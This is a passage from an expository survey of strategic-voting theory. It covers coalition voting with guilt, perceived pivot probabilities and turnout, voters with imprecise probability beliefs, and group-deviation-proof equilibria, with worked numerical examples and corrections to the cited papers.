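In this model, the sincere equilibrium and the two-candidate equilibria coexist only exactly at the limit. In the standard pivotal-voter model, any pair of candidates can become the front-runners just because everyone expects them to. The group model also lets strength of preference matter in a large election. But its predictions depend on which groups exist. If the electorate contains enough different rankings of the candidates, sincere and two-candidate equilibria can coexist after all.

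"Best response" also has a different meaning here, because it describes a group's choice given what the other groups do. If A's supporters unite behind B, a single member who votes for A instead has almost no effect on the result. Her own insincere vote is therefore a best response only if she values doing her part.

Bernhardt and colleagues model how the groups form, whereas Bouton and Ogden take them as given. A coalition for a candidate includes everyone who likes her best. It may also attract others who would rather join in voting for her than have everyone vote for their own favourite. Guilt stops members from free-riding. Suppose that sincere voting would give the left 40 per cent, the centre 35 and the right 25. The centrist can win if more than 5 per cent of the electorate is willing to switch from the right to the centre. The other right-wing voters can stay with their candidate,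 so all three candidates keep some votes.

How many right-wing voters are willing to join a coalition behind the centrist depends on the weight they give to expressing support. Suppose the candidates stand at 0, ½ and 1, and a voter's dissatisfaction grows with the square of her distance from a candidate. If expression and the result count equally, every right-wing voter would join a coalition that made the centrist beat the left. If expression has 80% of the weight, only those whose ideal policy is below about 0.92 would join. But if the centrist is ahead under sincere voting, everyone votes sincerely in the only equilibrium, because the centrist's supporters are getting the result they want and nobody ranks the centrist last.

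### How fast perceived influence must vanish

Voters may instead turn out because they overestimate their own influence. Meir and Ghalme replace the true pivot probability with a perceived one, which depends on the expected number of votes and on the expected margin as a share of those votes. The perceived probability has *strongly vanishing pivotality* if it falls to zero as the electorate grows, even when voters expect a tie, as the true probability does. In the limit, only people with no net cost then vote. It has *weakly vanishing pivotality* if, as the electorate grows, it falls to zero whenever either side has a fixed lead but stays above some positive level when voters expect a tie.

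With weakly vanishing pivotality, a large turnout is possible if there is a cutoff cost at which both sides would cast the same number of votes. Near that cutoff, voters expect a close race and think that their votes matter. If one side pulled well ahead, voters would think their votes mattered less, and turnout would fall back towards the level that produces a near-tie.

Suppose that 60 per cent of a million citizens favour A and the rest favour B. All of B's supporters and one in six of A's can vote at no cost. The other A-supporters have costs spread evenly from zero to the full value of a victory. If voters correctly judged their chances of changing the result, B would win by roughly 400,000 votes to 100,000. If A's supporters instead voted whenever their cost was below 0.6 of the value of victory, each side would cast 400,000 votes. Now suppose voters estimate their influence at 1/(*m*√*n*),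 up to a maximum above 0.6, where *m* is the expected margin as a share of the votes and *n* is the expected number of votes. In one equilibrium, the cutoff is just above 0.6, about 80 per cent of citizens vote, and A has an expected lead of 1,500 votes. Because turnout varies randomly, A wins only about 95 per cent of the time.

The result depends on how strongly the perceived chance responds to the margin. If it is 1/(*m*²√*n*), A's expected lead is about four percentage points, and the majority is practically certain to get its choice. If it is 1/(√*m*√*n*), the expected lead is only about three votes, and the election is close to a coin toss. More generally, if perceived influence is proportional to *m*<sup>−α</sup>*n*<sup>−β</sup>, A's chance of winning approaches certainty when α is greater than 2β and one half when α is smaller. (Meir and Ghalme's text reverses this condition, but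 it follows from their formula for how quickly the cutoff settles and agrees with their simulations.)

Even then, the majority's choice does not always win. In the stable equilibrium, the winner is the side that gains more votes when the cutoff rises slightly above the point of equality, and that side is not necessarily the larger one. The equilibrium in which only people with no voting cost vote also still exists, and B wins in that equilibrium in the example.

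In this example, a citizen at the cutoff thinks she has about a 60 per cent chance of deciding the election, when the true chance of a tie is about 1 in 9,000. Meir and Ghalme cite a 2020 field experiment by Alan Gerber and colleagues in which people greatly overestimated the chance of a close result, but the experiment is weak support for errors this large.

They also offer a less demanding interpretation, in which voters judge their chances correctly but care more about larger elections. This is consistent with Evren's finding that altruists stay home when their numbers are known. In that case both sides have the same spread of costs, so the larger side leads at every cutoff and there is no near-tie to sustain turnout.

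None of this makes it worthwhile to vote for the less preferred of two candidates. Inflated estimates also would not restore sincere voting under common values. If a voter doubles her estimate of every pivot probability, the odds that one alternative is better than the other, given a tie, stay the same.

### Voters who consider a range of probabilities

Some voters may be too unsure to assign a single probability to each possible result. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (Surugue and Destercke, 2026) lets them consider a set of probabilities instead. A voter then judges a switch to another candidate by the lowest and highest expected gains across that set. A pessimistic voter switches only if the lowest expected gain is not negative and the highest is positive.

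Suppose one voter is choosing between A and B, another is certain to vote for C, and a third prefers B to C and C to A. Alphabetical order breaks ties. The third voter should vote for B if the first does, but for C if the first votes for A, because a vote for B would then create a three-way tie that A wins. The third voter knows only that the chance of the first voting for A is between 50 and 100 per cent. If she counts a change to a better winner as 1 and to a worse one as −1, switching from B to C has an expected gain between 0 and 1, so even a pessimist switches. If the chance of a vote for A could be as low as 40 per cent, the lowest expected gain would be −0.2, and a pessimist would stay with B.

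Wider uncertainty can therefore lead a pessimistic voter to keep voting sincerely. Suppose a poll of the other voters gives C 40 votes, B 37 and A 24, and an A-supporter ranks C last. If she thinks each figure could be wrong by up to five votes, A cannot win, so switching to B can help and cannot hurt. If she thinks the figures could be wrong by up to ten, A might be close enough to C for her vote to matter, and she stays with A.

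Surugue and Destercke prove that pessimistic voters who revise their votes in response to polls eventually reach an equilibrium, provided that they give less weight to scores further from the poll. They also describe ten voters who give equal weight to all nearby scores and supposedly keep returning to the same votes. That example does not work as printed, because it counts one possible score as both a gain and a loss for the first voter who switches. The score is only a loss, so her gains and losses cancel and she has no reason to switch.

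Their model has no cost of voting, and adding one to the pessimistic rule would be hard. In nearly any election, some plausible score makes a vote useless. A voter who judged turning out by its worst plausible case would see only the cost and stay home.

### When voters can change their votes together

In an ordinary equilibrium, no voter can gain by changing only her own vote, but a group might gain if its members all changed theirs. Han, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, define equilibria that rule this out for groups of up to *k* people. In an *ex-ante Bayesian k-strong equilibrium*, no such group can change its members' strategies so that, before seeing their signals, at least one member expects to do better and none expects to do worse. When *k* is 1, this is the usual Bayes-Nash equilibrium. In a weaker version, a group changes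 its strategies only if no member would expect to do worse after any signal she might receive.

With two alternatives and private values, sincere voting passes this test for groups of any size, because people who prefer A can never help A by voting for B. The problem is harder when voters have common information but opposed aims. In *Aggregating Information and Preferences with Bounded-Size Deviations*, Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025) study a majority that wants A in one state of the world and B in the other, and a minority that wants the reverse. In their model, voting is free and nobody abstains.

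Suppose there are 1,000 voters, 600 of them in the majority, that the two states are equally likely and matter equally, and that each signal is correct with probability 0.8. If everyone votes sincerely, majority members follow their signals and minority members vote against theirs. In the state where the majority wants A, A can expect 480 votes from the majority and 80 from minority members with wrong signals, for a total of 560. A single minority member can do almost nothing to change the result. But if 300 of them agree to vote for B whatever their signals, A's expected total falls by 60 to 500, exactly half. A slightly larger group would defeat A in most elections. In the other state, B would have won anyway, so the plan does not hurt them.

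Sincere voting in a large electorate with these proportions therefore withstands groups of up to 30 per cent of all voters. Han and colleagues show that no pattern of voting can withstand larger groups here if it avoids weakly dominated strategies and gives the majority its informed choice almost every time. Their general bound depends on the majority's share of voters and the accuracy of the signals. When both signals are correct with probability 0.8, the bound takes the following values.

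| Majority's share | Largest group that sincere voting withstands | Bound for any pattern of voting |
|---|---|---|
| Above 62.5% | any size | any size |
| 60% | 30% of voters | 30% of voters |
| 51% | 3% of voters | about 15% of voters |

As the majority shrinks to one half, the bound approaches a quarter of the difference between the chances of a given signal in the two states. Here that difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the bound approaches 15 per cent. A very narrow majority can therefore get its way if the minority can organise only small groups.

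But sincere voting does not achieve this. To reach the bound when the majority has 51 per cent, half of the minority votes for A and the other half for B, whatever their signals. Their votes cancel, and the majority's signals decide the election. It is hard to see why a minority would do this, since it helps the other side.

The definition permits such behaviour because Han and colleagues count a way of voting as an equilibrium if the possible gains from changing it vanish as the electorate grows. A lone voter's possible gain vanishes under almost any pattern that produces a clear winner, so the definition barely restricts her. But if voting had a small cost, the minority members whose votes cancel would do better to stay home.
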